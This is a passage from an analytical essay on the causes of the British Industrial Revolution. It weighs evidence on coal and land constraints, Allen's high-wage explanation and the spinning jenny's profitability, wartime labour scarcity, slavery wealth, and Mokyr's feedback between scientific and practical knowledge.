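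The paper attributes the remainder to "structural change". New techniques made land less important, so this does not mean that technology mattered less. The paper acknowledges that whether to call this productivity or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. The result is useful because it shows that many of the new techniques saved land.

### Assumptions and rival estimates

The wage equation assumes that workers earned what they added to output, a strong assumption for an age of serfs and landlords. If employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates would not change. If underpayment gradually decreased, the resulting rise in wages would appear in the estimates as productivity growth, though Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened too slowly to matter much. The results are similar with wages for farm labourers or craftsmen. If people worked many more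 days a year after 1600, as some historians believe, estimated productivity growth is slightly higher, at 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% after 1810.

I would expect more disagreement about the size of α.

Taken literally, Bouscasse and colleagues' figures mean that landowners received more than half of national income before 1760 and workers less than a quarter. Clark puts land's share much lower. Bouscasse and colleagues note that α overstates land's share if farmers cannot easily substitute labour for land, and that under one plausible assumption an α of 0.70 is consistent with a share of 0.46. If land's share started smaller, it had less room to fall, and structural change probably explains less of Britain's growth. They also hold α constant until 1760, because their data on rents and capital start then, so they could not have detected an earlier fall.

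Clark's own productivity series is very different, although it uses much the same wages. He calculates productivity growth as a weighted average of the growth in wages, rents and the return on capital, and finds productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Part of the gap comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series that created a false drop of about a fifth in the 1540s, which he corrected in 2016. The two estimates also use different rents and land shares. Early rents are very hard to measure. Between 1250 and 1500 they fall by 32% in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45% in his 2016 series. Wages and population are better documented, which is a good reason to prefer the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues for the period before 1600.

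### The organic economy

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall in α mainly to coal-fired steam power, relying on the historian E. A. Wrigley, but their equations do not include fuel. Wrigley's *The industrial revolution and energy* (2015) describes the Industrial Revolution as an escape from the constraints of an "organic economy", in which nearly all energy comes from plants. People and draught animals ate what grew on the land, and wood provided heat, so more energy of any kind required more land. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley argues that photosynthesis set a limit that ruled out prolonged growth.

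Iron is his clearest example. Smelting 10,000 tons of it with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. According to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution?*, he estimated that woodland covering half of Britain could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. Britain made 2.5 million tonnes in 1850. Coal removed the limit because miners could draw on energy that plants had stored over millions of years instead of waiting for each year's growth.

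The table gives Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules a year.

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share of the total | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

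Coal supplied half of energy in 1700, well before the classic inventions. People burned it mainly for heat, in homes and in trades such as brewing, brickmaking and glassmaking. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of England's coal in 1800. Steam therefore cannot explain much of the early fall in α. This is consistent with the very small measured contribution of steam to growth before 1830.

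Better farming, imported food, or a shift of spending from food to manufactures could also have kept rents down. Tepper and Borowiecki, who use a different Malthusian model, credit Britain's escape mainly to better technology and the move out of agriculture, and give coal, capital and trade a minor role. The evidence that land became less important is stronger than the evidence that coal was the main reason.

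### Land overseas

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz added colonial land to Wrigley's argument. He thought the richest parts of China and Europe faced similar land shortages in the eighteenth century, and that Britain escaped because it had accessible coal and could import the produce of the Americas. He measured the coal and the imports in "ghost acres", the land Britain would have needed to produce substitutes at home.

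The Victorian Web gives his figures for about 1830, when Britain had 17 million acres of arable land and 25 million of pasture. Replacing American cotton with wool would have taken another 23 million acres of pasture. Replacing West Indian sugar with wheat would have taken at least 2 million, and replacing Canadian timber 1 million. Coal saved 15 million acres of forest. On these figures, trade saved Britain more land than coal did, but nearly all of trade's saving came from cotton. People probably would not have bought that much wool, since cotton sold so well because it was cheap.

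Pomeranz's calculation also leaves out the land that Britain used to make its exports. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, include it and find that Britain's exports usually took more land to produce than its imports did. The early nineteenth century was an exception, but the North American import that used the most land then was potash, an ash product used in industry, rather than cotton or timber. Coal generally saved more land than trade did. This weakens the argument about colonial land considerably, though it does not show that Britain could have obtained cotton elsewhere on the same terms.

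### Coalfields and the growth of cities

If coal was important to industrial growth, places near coalfields should have grown faster once people knew how to use coal in industry. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, test this with the populations of about 2,200 European cities from 1300 to 1900. In simplified form, their equation is

log population = city effect + year effect + b × log(nearness to coal) × after + controls

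The variable "after" is 0 before the new techniques arrived and 1 from then on, so b measures how much more it mattered to be near coal afterwards. The city effect removes permanent advantages, such as being a capital, and the year effect removes growth common to all cities. The controls include access to the sea, suitability for growing potatoes and the state each city belonged to.

People may have opened mines because a city was nearby, so the study predicts each city's nearness to coal from its nearness to rocks of the Carboniferous period, which formed about 300 million years ago and often contain coal. It finds no relationship between coal and city growth before 1750 and a strong one afterwards. Outside the United Kingdom the effect appears later, as one would expect if the techniques spread from Britain.

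In a 2014 version of the paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke attribute about 60% of European urban growth between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technology. The study is strong evidence that coal influenced where industry grew, but this figure depends on how much Europe as a whole would have grown without coal, which is much less certain. To calculate it, they subtract the estimated effect of nearness to coal from each city's size in 1900. Their measure of nearness reaches zero only at 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield, so the calculation takes some growth away from every city in Europe, and a different zero point would give a different percentage. Cities near coal may also have attracted people and firms that would otherwise have prospered elsewhere, and the study measures city populations rather than incomes.

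### The case against coal

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, argue that England's coal reserves contributed almost nothing to its income. In more than 200 leases from north-east England, the payment mine operators made to landowners for each ton of coal averaged about 10% of the price at the mine. If landowners had expected coal to become much harder to extract, they would have left it in the ground until the price rose, or demanded far more for it. In an earlier draft, Clark and Jacks simulate a coalfield with steeply rising costs and find that the payment in the 1740s would have been about ten times what landowners received. They conclude that miners could have dug much more coal before 1760 if there had been demand for it.

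They also estimate that productivity in coal mining grew by 0.10% a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, compared with 3.1% in cotton textiles. Mining made up 1.6% of GDP on average, so its productivity gains added about 0.002 percentage points to annual growth. Londoners paid less for coal mainly because shipping costs and taxes fell.

These figures show that the mining industry itself added little to growth, but they do not measure how much other industries depended on mining. An input can be a small part of costs because it is abundant, and still be very hard to replace. In 1875–84, British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, yet coal was a small part of their costs.

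Clark and Jacks therefore estimate the cost of doing without English coal. In their draft, they estimate that if the coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, the extra transport would have cost 3.9% of GDP. If Europe had had no coal at all, Britain could have imported timber from the Baltic. Fernihough and O'Rourke report that, in the published article, the estimated cost of this is no more than 4% of GDP, even in the 1860s. At Britain's average growth rate for 1700–1870, 4% is about eight years of growth in income per person.

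The draft agrees with Wrigley that Britain could not have grown this wood itself. Replacing only the coal that English households burned in the 1860s would have required 25 million acres of woodland, when England had 26 million acres of farmland. Households used about 35% of the coal, so replacing all of it at the same yield would have taken about 72 million acres, more than the whole area of Britain. The 4% estimate therefore depends on foreign forests supplying enormous quantities of wood without a large rise in price. Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic supplies would have been strained by the 1860s, but point out that the textile revolution was well under way by the 1820s and 1830s. Their argument is convincing for those decades but much less so for the age of railways and heavy industry.

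### Coal without industry

England had mined coal since the Middle Ages, and Belgium and the Ruhr also had coalfields, but none of them had an industrial revolution before the eighteenth century. Pomeranz explains China's lack of one by the distance between its coal in the north and its most commercial regions near the southern coast. That distance might explain why Chinese manufacturers did not use more coal, but it cannot explain why Europeans who lived beside coalfields did not industrialise earlier.

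Lack of coal is also a poor explanation for failure to industrialise. The economic historian Joel Mokyr notes that the Dutch had peat and wind and could import coal by sea, yet industrialised later than Belgium. Coal in Ireland cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain, but fuel was at most 4% of costs outside metalworking. Mokyr calculated that expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than 10%, which lower wages should have offset. He also argues that without coal, inventors would have worked on replacing it, for example by improving water power. Others reply that cheap coal gave British inventors a reason to design machines that burned it. On either view, coal became valuable to industry only once people had techniques for using it.

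### Whether release from land was necessary

Release from land was not enough for sustained growth. Bouscasse and colleagues simulate a fall in α from 0.49 to 0.22 while productivity stays constant. (Both values come from a version of the model in which days worked can vary.) Wages rise by 92% at once, because workers receive a larger share of output, but the population then grows and wages slowly return to their old level. With productivity growth of 6% a decade, by contrast, wages eventually rise fourfold if α stays at 0.49 and nineteenfold if it falls to 0.22.

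Whether it was necessary is harder to decide, because the model and Wrigley treat land differently. In the model, land slows growth but never stops it, since high enough productivity can produce any amount of output from a fixed area. Even with α at 0.49, productivity growth of 10% a decade, which the paper calls a modern rate, would eventually raise wages twentyfold. Wrigley's limit is physical, because an acre of woodland supplies only enough fuel to smelt a certain amount of iron. Furnaces can become more efficient, but hardly by enough to build a railway network and heat the homes of 20 million people with English wood.

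Growth could begin without a full release from land. Productivity rose for a century and a half before 1760, and water drove many of the early cotton mills. But by the mid-nineteenth century Britain had three times as many people and made far more iron, and growth on that scale needed a very large substitute for land. Britain used coal, which imported timber could probably have replaced for only a few decades. This fits Wrigley's work, which emphasizes why the Industrial Revolution did not quickly end. A society without accessible coal might have had the inventions of the 1760s and then seen its prosperity fade, unless it found another source of energy in time.

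## Wages, capital and the demand for machines

Coal may have mattered both because it saved land and because it was cheap. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that labour in eighteenth-century Britain was expensive relative to machinery and fuel. Machines that used more capital and coal to save labour were therefore profitable in Britain when they would have lost money elsewhere. Inventors worked on what they expected to be profitable, so they developed these machines in Britain. Later improvements cut running costs until the machines were profitable in other countries too.

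In a summary for VoxEU, Allen traces these prices to trade. As English cloth captured foreign markets, London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to 500,000 in 1700. Demand for workers kept wages high, and wood became so scarce that Londoners switched to coal. Energy on the coalfields around Newcastle was the cheapest in the world.

*The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen, 2007) compares the cost of labour with the cost of capital by dividing a building labourer's wage by the yearly cost of owning equipment. That yearly cost is the equipment's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and 5% for wear. England and France had similar ratios until about 1600. The ratio then rose in England and fell in France, and by the eighteenth century it was as much as two and a half times higher in England.

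### The spinning jenny

Allen tests the argument on Hargreaves's spinning jenny, which let one woman spin on many spindles driven by a single wheel. A hand wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while a jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings. Women bought the early jennies to use at home, and merchants paid them by the amount of yarn they spun.

A jenny paid if the labour it saved was worth more than the cost of buying and maintaining it. Allen calculates the rate of return, r, which is the interest rate at which the yearly savings are worth exactly the purchase price:

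price = sum, for years t = 1 to 10, of (wage × days saved − maintenance) ÷ (1 + r)^t

days saved = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Y is the number of days worked in a year, which Allen puts at 250. D is the share of a full day that a woman spent spinning, and he uses 0.4 because most spinners had other work. He puts P, her output on the jenny relative to the wheel, at 3. A jenny therefore saved 250 × 0.4 × (1 − 1/3), or about 67 days of labour a year.

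| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Full-time wage per day | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Value of labour saved per year | 34.7 shillings | 30 livres |
| Maintenance per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Net saving per year | 27.7 shillings | 16 livres |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

(There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 sous in a livre.) Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was an excellent purchase in England and a poor one in France. Allen had no jenny prices for India, so he estimated one from the relative cost of capital goods, and he assumed that women earned half as much as men. His estimated return was −5.2%, so ten years of savings would have recovered only about three quarters of the price.

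Many of the inputs are rough. Allen found prices only for large workshop jennies and halved them. He took the maintenance cost from a hand-operated spinning machine used in India in the 1950s. He therefore tries other values for D and P. Across these, the English return ranges from 12% to 59%. The French return reaches 15% only if a jenny quadrupled output and women spun for half of each day, and the Indian return never exceeds 7.3%.

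Spinners' behaviour fits these figures. Britain had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories, although the French government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Did the Industrial Revolution Happen in Britain in the Eighteenth Century?* reports a similar contrast for Arkwright's water-powered cotton mills. Allen estimates that a mill returned 40% in England and 9% in France. In the late 1780s, Britain had about 150 large mills and France had four.

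### Spinners' pay

Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, object that English spinners earned very little. Allen relied on figures that the historian Craig Muldrew had drawn partly from pamphlets, whose writers wanted to show that their branch of the cloth trade paid well. Humphries and Schneider used account books instead. Allen had assumed that a woman working full time could spin a pound of fibre a day, or about six pounds a week, but they find averages of between one and three and a half pounds a week in most of the accounts. A Widow Watson, who worked for an Essex cloth merchant, delivered 63 pounds in 32 weeks.

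Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replies that many of these records come from workhouses, charities and spinning schools, where people were likely to be slow or still learning, and that the other accounts do not show how many hours anyone worked. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time and so earned about 3.2 pence a day in the mid-eighteenth century, close to what Humphries and Schneider find after 1730.

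Allen is right about the schools, but Watson and 68 others in the Essex accounts worked for a commercial merchant. It is hard to establish whether they worked full time. Single women in the records spun at most about 25% more than married women. Humphries and Schneider infer from this that most women in both groups worked full time, but Allen points out that most could equally have worked part time.

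He also offers new evidence on how fast women could spin. According to a history of the cotton trade published in 1823, spinning a pound of coarse cotton cost 9 pence in 1760. Allen divides this by a maidservant's wage of about 8.3 pence a day and concludes that a pound took 1.09 days. This assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which is the point in dispute. An American government study of 1899 is better evidence because it recorded the hours hand spinning took, and it implies 1.15 days a pound. At that speed, a spinner paid 9 pence a pound would have earned 7.8 pence for a full day's work, close to the 8 pence Allen assumes for those years. The wage he assumes therefore looks reasonable for coarse cotton, though most spinners in the account books worked with wool or flax.

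His account of wage trends is weaker. His original series showed earnings rising from 8 pence a day in 1750 to 12 pence in the early 1770s, which made it look as if higher wages had prompted mechanisation. In their rejoinder, *Losing the thread* (2020), Humphries and Schneider object that he later dropped this peak.

### Would the jenny have paid in France?

The French return depends on the price of the jenny as well as on wages. At the exchange rate Allen uses, a jenny cost 84 livres in England and 140 in France, a difference of 67%, while English wages were only 39% higher than French wages. If French women could have bought jennies at the English price, their return would have been about 22%, well above the 15% available elsewhere. Machines may have cost more in France because few people there could build them. If so, the French return reflects a shortage of mechanics as well as cheap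 labour.

The number of hours worked matters even more. The French wage of 9 sous was for full-time work. A Frenchwoman who spun full time would have saved 167 days of labour a year with a jenny, and her return would have been about 42%. Allen's contrast between the countries therefore depends on part-time work in France as well as on high wages in England. If most French spinners worked full time, we would need another explanation for why so few bought jennies.

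Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, question the assumption in Allen's formula that a woman with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in less time. They think it more realistic that she would work as long as before and sell more yarn, and they find that the jenny would then have been profitable in both countries. With Allen's figures, a Frenchwoman who sold three times as much yarn at the old price would have gained 90 livres a year instead of 30.

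Allen accepts that this is more realistic, but points out that the jenny sped up only the spinning. Spinning a pound of cotton by hand took 1 day, and cleaning, carding and reeling it by hand took another 1.07 days. If a jenny cut the spinning to a third of a day, the total fell from 2.07 days to 1.40, so a woman who did all the work herself could produce only about 48% more yarn. By this rough calculation, the jenny returned about 22% in England and lost money in France. The result would be different if relatives did the carding or if she could buy cotton ready to spin.

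In another paper, Gragnolati and colleagues argue that the size of the market determined whether buying machines was worthwhile. Sales had to grow enough afterwards to cover the machines' cost, and for some time this happened only in England. On this view, relative prices matter but are not enough to explain why machines were adopted. The slow spread of jennies in France is much better established than any particular estimate of their rate of return.

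### Builders' wages and the cost of work

Allen's broader comparison of wages and capital costs uses the pay of building workers. Judy Stephenson found that the usual London figures were what contractors charged their clients, and that the workers received up to 30% less. Allen replies that the right correction is about 8% for craftsmen and 17% for labourers, and that many workers earned extra through piece rates. Stephenson (2018) maintains in *Mistaken wages* that Allen's day rates are not wages at all.

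Even the largest correction to English wages would not close the gap with France. In Allen's index, labour makes up half the cost of producing equipment, so lower wages also make capital cheaper. If English wages were 30% lower than he thought, the English ratio of wages to the price of capital would fall by only about 16%, and the gap would shrink from 2.5 times to about 2.1 times.

A more basic objection is that British workers may have earned more because they did more. If an English labourer earned 39% more than a French one and did 39% more work in a day, an employer would pay the same for each piece of work in either country. A machine that ran at the same speed whoever operated it would then save no more money in England than in France. A quick spinner might also have worked a jenny faster and so made it more profitable, but that would be due to her skill, not the price of labour.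 In Broadstreet's *Where have all the workers gone?*, Bruno Caprettini writes that Mokyr and fellow economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda think the quality of its workforce set Britain apart. A study of 41 English counties also finds that industry grew where wages were low.

Allen points to other signs of high living standards. Wheat rose from 20% of the grain in English bread in 1688 to 62.5% in 1764, and Englishmen were among the tallest in the world. This is good evidence that English workers lived well, but productive workers can live well without being expensive to employ.

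### From profit to invention

Allen's figures explain who would have bought a jenny better than they explain who would have invented one. He reasons that nobody had a motive to develop a machine that nobody would use. Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, spent about three years on the jenny with money from a local merchant, and Allen puts the development cost at no more than £500. Arkwright's backers spent £13,000 on roller spinning. The total saving from an invention also depends on how much people produce with it, which may be why the Dutch, who had high wages but no cotton industry, did not invent the jenny.

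Inventors did not always need a market. The French state paid for an automatic loom and a steam tractor that were too expensive for anyone to use. Samuel Crompton expected the trade to find his spinning mule useful, but he did not patent it. Low wages may therefore have kept machines out of French cottages without preventing Frenchmen from inventing them.

High wages also do not explain why the jenny appeared in the 1760s. With the costs in the table, an English jenny would have returned 15% at a wage of 3.8 pence a day. In Allen's series, spinners earned 6 pence by 1700. If a jenny had cost about the same then, it would have been a good investment more than sixty years before Hargreaves built one. The growth of the cotton trade after 1750 may explain part of the delay.

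The last step of the argument is better supported. British engineers also found ways to use less of the inputs that were cheap at home. Their steam engines eventually burned so much less coal that they were worth using even where coal was expensive. Crompton's mule, which combined the jenny with Arkwright's rollers, spread abroad because it made yarn so cheaply. Later countries could therefore industrialise without Britain's high wages. If Allen is right, industrialising independently would have been harder, because some society would have needed a reason to build the first machines when they were barely profitable.

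### Labour scarcity within Britain

Comparisons between Britain and France are weak evidence because the countries differed in so many ways. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, compare places within England and Wales during the wars with France of 1793–1815, when the army and navy at their peak took 10–14% of adult men. They divide the country into about 2,600 equal areas and use army records and ships' muster rolls to estimate how many men each area lost. They use newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find out which machines farmers owned.

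They count 3,878 machines that replaced manual work, most of them for threshing, which separates grain from straw. Threshing by hand took up about half of winter farm labour, and one parish reported that a machine did ten months of threshing in two. Another 997 machines, such as turnip cutters, did jobs that farmers had not done before. If farmers bought machines because labour was scarce, recruitment should have increased purchases of machines that replaced manual work much more than purchases of the others.

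The results match this prediction. Before adjustment for other differences between areas, those with one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) more recruitment had 0.2 standard deviations more labour-saving machines. Adjustment makes this difference somewhat smaller. For the other machines, the relationship disappears after adjustment.

The military might have recruited in places that were already different, so Voth and colleagues also use the depth of the sea. Large warships anchored in about 15 metres of water and sent small boats ashore to seize men, so places near deep water lost more men than equally coastal places near shallow water. Smithdon in Norfolk was 2.4 kilometres from deep water and had 14 labour-saving machines, while nearby Clackclose was 39 kilometres away and had seven. Across all coastal areas, one standard deviation more naval recruitment led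 to 0.57–0.92 standard deviations more labour-saving machines and had no clear effect on other machines. The depth of the sea could have influenced farming through trade, but deep water was no closer to the main commercial ports than shallow water.

Voth and colleagues attribute the larger coastal estimate mainly to gaps in the recruitment records, which would make the simpler comparison understate the effect. The response was also stronger in areas that had trained at least two mechanics, so scarce labour and skill seem to have had a combined effect. In the more cautious 2026 version of the paper, they write that the evidence "suggests" a causal link.

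This is the best evidence for Allen's view that scarce labour encourages the use of machines, and it does not depend on disputed wage figures. It is weaker evidence about invention, because the Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle had already built the threshing machine. It also doesn't show how many more machines Britain as a whole had because of the war, since comparing areas leaves out any effect they all shared, and some of the machines sold where men were scarce might otherwise have gone to farms elsewhere.

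### Wealth from slavery

Machines also required capital, and some of Britain's came from slavery. British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807, and British owners kept many people enslaved on Caribbean plantations until abolition in 1833. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that profits from slavery helped finance industry. Critics reply that profits from the slave trade itself were only about 0.5% of GDP. The economic historian Barbara Solow estimated that profits from slaveholding were much larger, at about 5% of GDP, or 80% of domestic investment.

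*Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) identifies where slaveholders lived from records of the compensation the government paid them after abolition. Rich places might have produced both slaveholders and factories, so the study looks for differences in slaveholding wealth that arose by chance. Bad weather lengthened some slave voyages, and more captives died as water ran out and disease spread. Traders who lost money on these voyages were more likely to leave the business, and the places their families came from had less slaveholding wealth in 1833.

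In places with one standard deviation more of this wealth, the share of workers in manufacturing was 0.90 standard deviations higher and the share in agriculture was 0.75 standard deviations lower. These places also had 0.83 standard deviations more cotton mills in 1838. But these local differences do not measure the effect on Britain as a whole, because workers and investment could have moved from one part of the country to another.

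Heblich and colleagues build a model of the whole economy in which slaveholders invest part of their wealth in Britain, mostly near home, and manufacturing needs more capital than farming. They use it to calculate what Britain would have looked like in 1833 without slavery. They estimate that slavery wealth raised national income by 3.5%, about a decade's growth at the time, and raised local income by more than 40% in the places most involved in slavery. Capitalists' income rose by 11%, while landowners lost slightly.

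The national figure depends on the model, especially on how easily manufacturers could have raised money elsewhere. If they could have borrowed from other investors on similar terms, slavery wealth added less to industry than the model implies. By comparison, Broadberry's growth rates imply that British income per person rose by about 70% between 1700 and 1833. Slavery could therefore have greatly enriched particular towns and influenced where factories opened, while accounting for only a small part of the growth in national income.

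## Useful knowledge and mechanical skill

High wages and plentiful capital can make a machine worth buying, but someone has to know how to design and build it. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that growth continued after the early inventions because scientific understanding and practical technique began to improve each other.

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is knowing why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to do it. For example, the fact that water boils at a higher temperature under pressure is propositional knowledge, while the instructions for making a pressure cooker are prescriptive. Propositional knowledge includes science and simple facts, such as where a mineral occurs.

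### Why inventions stopped improving

Medieval Europeans had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually the printing press, but none of these led to a continuous flow of further inventions. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr explains this by arguing that people before the Industrial Revolution usually knew that a technique worked but not why. They could improve it only by trial and error, which soon stopped yielding results.

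Understanding how a process works can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to improve it. Suppose a recipe for steel has ten steps and there are three ways of doing each. A steelmaker who knows only the recipe has 3^10, or 59,049, versions to try. Understanding that only two of the steps affect the result would reduce that number to nine.

Understanding also keeps people from wasting years on perpetual motion machines or on turning lead into gold. It helps them persuade others, too. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and his advice might have spread sooner if he could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

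### From air pressure to steam

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) uses the steam engine to show how the two kinds of knowledge advance each other. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere has pressure. He filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury, and the mercury in the tube stayed about 76 centimetres high because the air was pressing on the mercury in the dish. Otto von Guericke then invented a vacuum pump and showed how strong this pressure was by pumping the air out of two joined metal hemispheres, which teams of horses could not pull apart.

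These experiments suggested that anyone who could make a vacuum cheaply could get the atmosphere to do work. When steam fills a cylinder under a piston and then cools, it condenses into a little water and leaves a near vacuum, so the air above pushes the piston down. The atmosphere presses on every square inch with a force of about 14.7 pounds. A piston 20 inches across has an area of 314 square inches, so with a perfect vacuum below it, the air would push it down with a force of about 4,600 pounds. Denis Papin had built model steam engines by 1707, and Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked on this principle.

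Historians disagree about how much Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew of Papin's work. The science came before his engine, but it is less certain that he needed it.

Technology helped science in return. Sadi Carnot studied steam engines in the 1820s to find out how much work heat could do, and his answer became part of thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens without the blurring and false colours of earlier ones. Scientists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped them find the explanation that Semmelweis had lacked. Mokyr's examples of later tools that speed up science include X-ray crystallography, lasers and AI.

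Mokyr explains why this matters for growth in the printed lecture, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. Extra capital, wider trade and better institutions all bring smaller gains as a country gets more of them. Technological progress would also slow if inventors had only a fixed stock of science to draw on. Mokyr compares new science to taller ladders that let people reach higher fruit.

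### The idea production function

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an idea production function:

new ideas = δ × research^λ × stock^φ

Research is the effort that goes into finding new ideas, and the stock is all the ideas people already have. The constant δ measures how productive research is. λ measures how the number of new ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.

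φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that they help, as a microscope helps a biologist. A negative φ means that new ideas become harder to find, because researchers have already found the easy ones.

| φ | New ideas from the same research after the stock doubles | Growth rate of the stock if research is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | Rises |
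| 1 | Twice as many | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | Falls |
| 0 | The same number | Falls |
| −2 | A quarter as many | Falls quickly |

Growth can slow even when φ is positive, because the same number of new ideas is a smaller proportion of a larger stock. Dividing the formula by the stock gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = δ × research^λ × stock^(φ−1)

The growth rate stays constant only if research grows fast enough to offset the last term, which requires

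λ × growth of research = (1 − φ) × growth of ideas

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the right side is three times the growth rate of ideas. For ideas to grow by 1% a year, research effort must therefore grow by 3% a year. After 70 years, the stock of ideas has doubled and research effort is eight times as large.

Mokyr's argument requires separate stocks of understanding and technique. In a simple version, with λ equal to 1,

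new techniques = δ × research × understanding^β × techniques^φ

β measures how much understanding helps inventors. If understanding stands still and φ is below 1, growth fades unless research keeps increasing, as in Mokyr's account of the Middle Ages. If understanding grows, it can take the place of extra research. With β = 1 and φ = −2, constant research is enough for techniques to grow by 1% a year as long as understanding grows by 3%.

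A similar formula describes how techniques help scientists. Even if each kind of knowledge helps the other, the feedback may be too weak to sustain growth. Suppose φ is 0 and β is 0.5 in both formulas. Doubling understanding then raises the flow of new techniques by 41%, and doubling techniques raises the flow of new understanding by the same amount. With constant research effort, growth slows down. It would continue at a steady rate only if both values of β were 1, or if one were high enough to make up for a lower value of the other. Positive feedback makes growth last longer, but growth may still depend on a rising number of researchers.

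### Evidence from printed books

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) tests the theory with about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then averaged 55 words, long enough to serve as summaries. Koschnick uses a language model trained on historical text to compare each title with earlier and later ones and estimate how innovative it was and how much it drew on other subjects. Astronomy, chemistry and mathematics count as propositional knowledge, while patents, navigation and technical manuals count as prescriptive.

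If Mokyr is right, practical works that drew more on theory should have become more innovative than other practical works, and theoretical works that drew more on practice should have become more innovative than other theoretical works. Koschnick finds that in the early seventeenth century, works that borrowed more in this way were less innovative or no different. The relationship gradually improved and became positive around 1740. Borrowing from poetry, drama or travel books shows no such change, and the result holds when another language model rewrites all the titles in a plain style.

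Koschnick compares titles in the same subject and year, so a general fashion for scientific words cannot easily explain the result. But differences in ability might, since able authors may have both read widely and written original books. University-educated authors and fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, did borrow more from other fields. Koschnick also does not measure how much knowledge people produced, so the study cannot show whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain growth.

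The date is also too late to explain the start of productivity growth if, as Bouscasse and colleagues think most likely, it came around 1600. In his lecture *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2023) attributes most growth before 1750 to trade and specialisation, with innovation gradually taking over afterwards. Feedback between science and technology could then explain why growth continued, but not why it began.

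Mokyr also thinks that British culture changed. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) look for this change in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They classify each work by how much of its language concerns science, religion or political economy, and measure how strongly it expresses a belief in progress. Works that combined science with political economy came to express a stronger belief in progress during the Enlightenment. From the eighteenth century on, so did works about industry, especially those that also drew on science and political economy.

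Almelhem and colleagues find that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. A 2024 version of their study, covering 173,031 works, had dated the separation to the late seventeenth century. The revision moves the change from long before the factories, in the 1680s, to shortly before them, in the 1750s. The link between industry and belief in progress is also hard to interpret, because people surrounded by new machines had good reason to believe in progress.

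### Inventors who knew little science

Few of the early textile inventors knew much science. Hargreaves could not read, and Crompton taught himself what mechanics he knew. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the new textile machines used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes". If this is right, feedback between science and technology contributed little to textiles, the industry that changed most.

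Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, accept that any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but argue that later machines needed much more skill. Arkwright's water frame had rollers, spindles and gears that had to fit together precisely. He developed it with a clockmaker, and an instrument maker lent him a smith and a watch-tool maker. Crompton's wooden mule had 20 to 30 spindles. Other craftsmen rebuilt it in iron and connected it to water power, and within a few years it could drive 400. One textile mill's 1799 insurance policy valued its power equipment at £350 and its machinery, described as "clockmaker's work", at £950.

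Steam engines were even harder to build. Newcomen could not make satisfactory valves until he had help from craftsmen near Birmingham. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly. In 1774 he moved to Birmingham, where the ironmaster John Wilkinson could supply accurate cylinders. Watt wrote that the main obstacle to building engines was "always smith-work".

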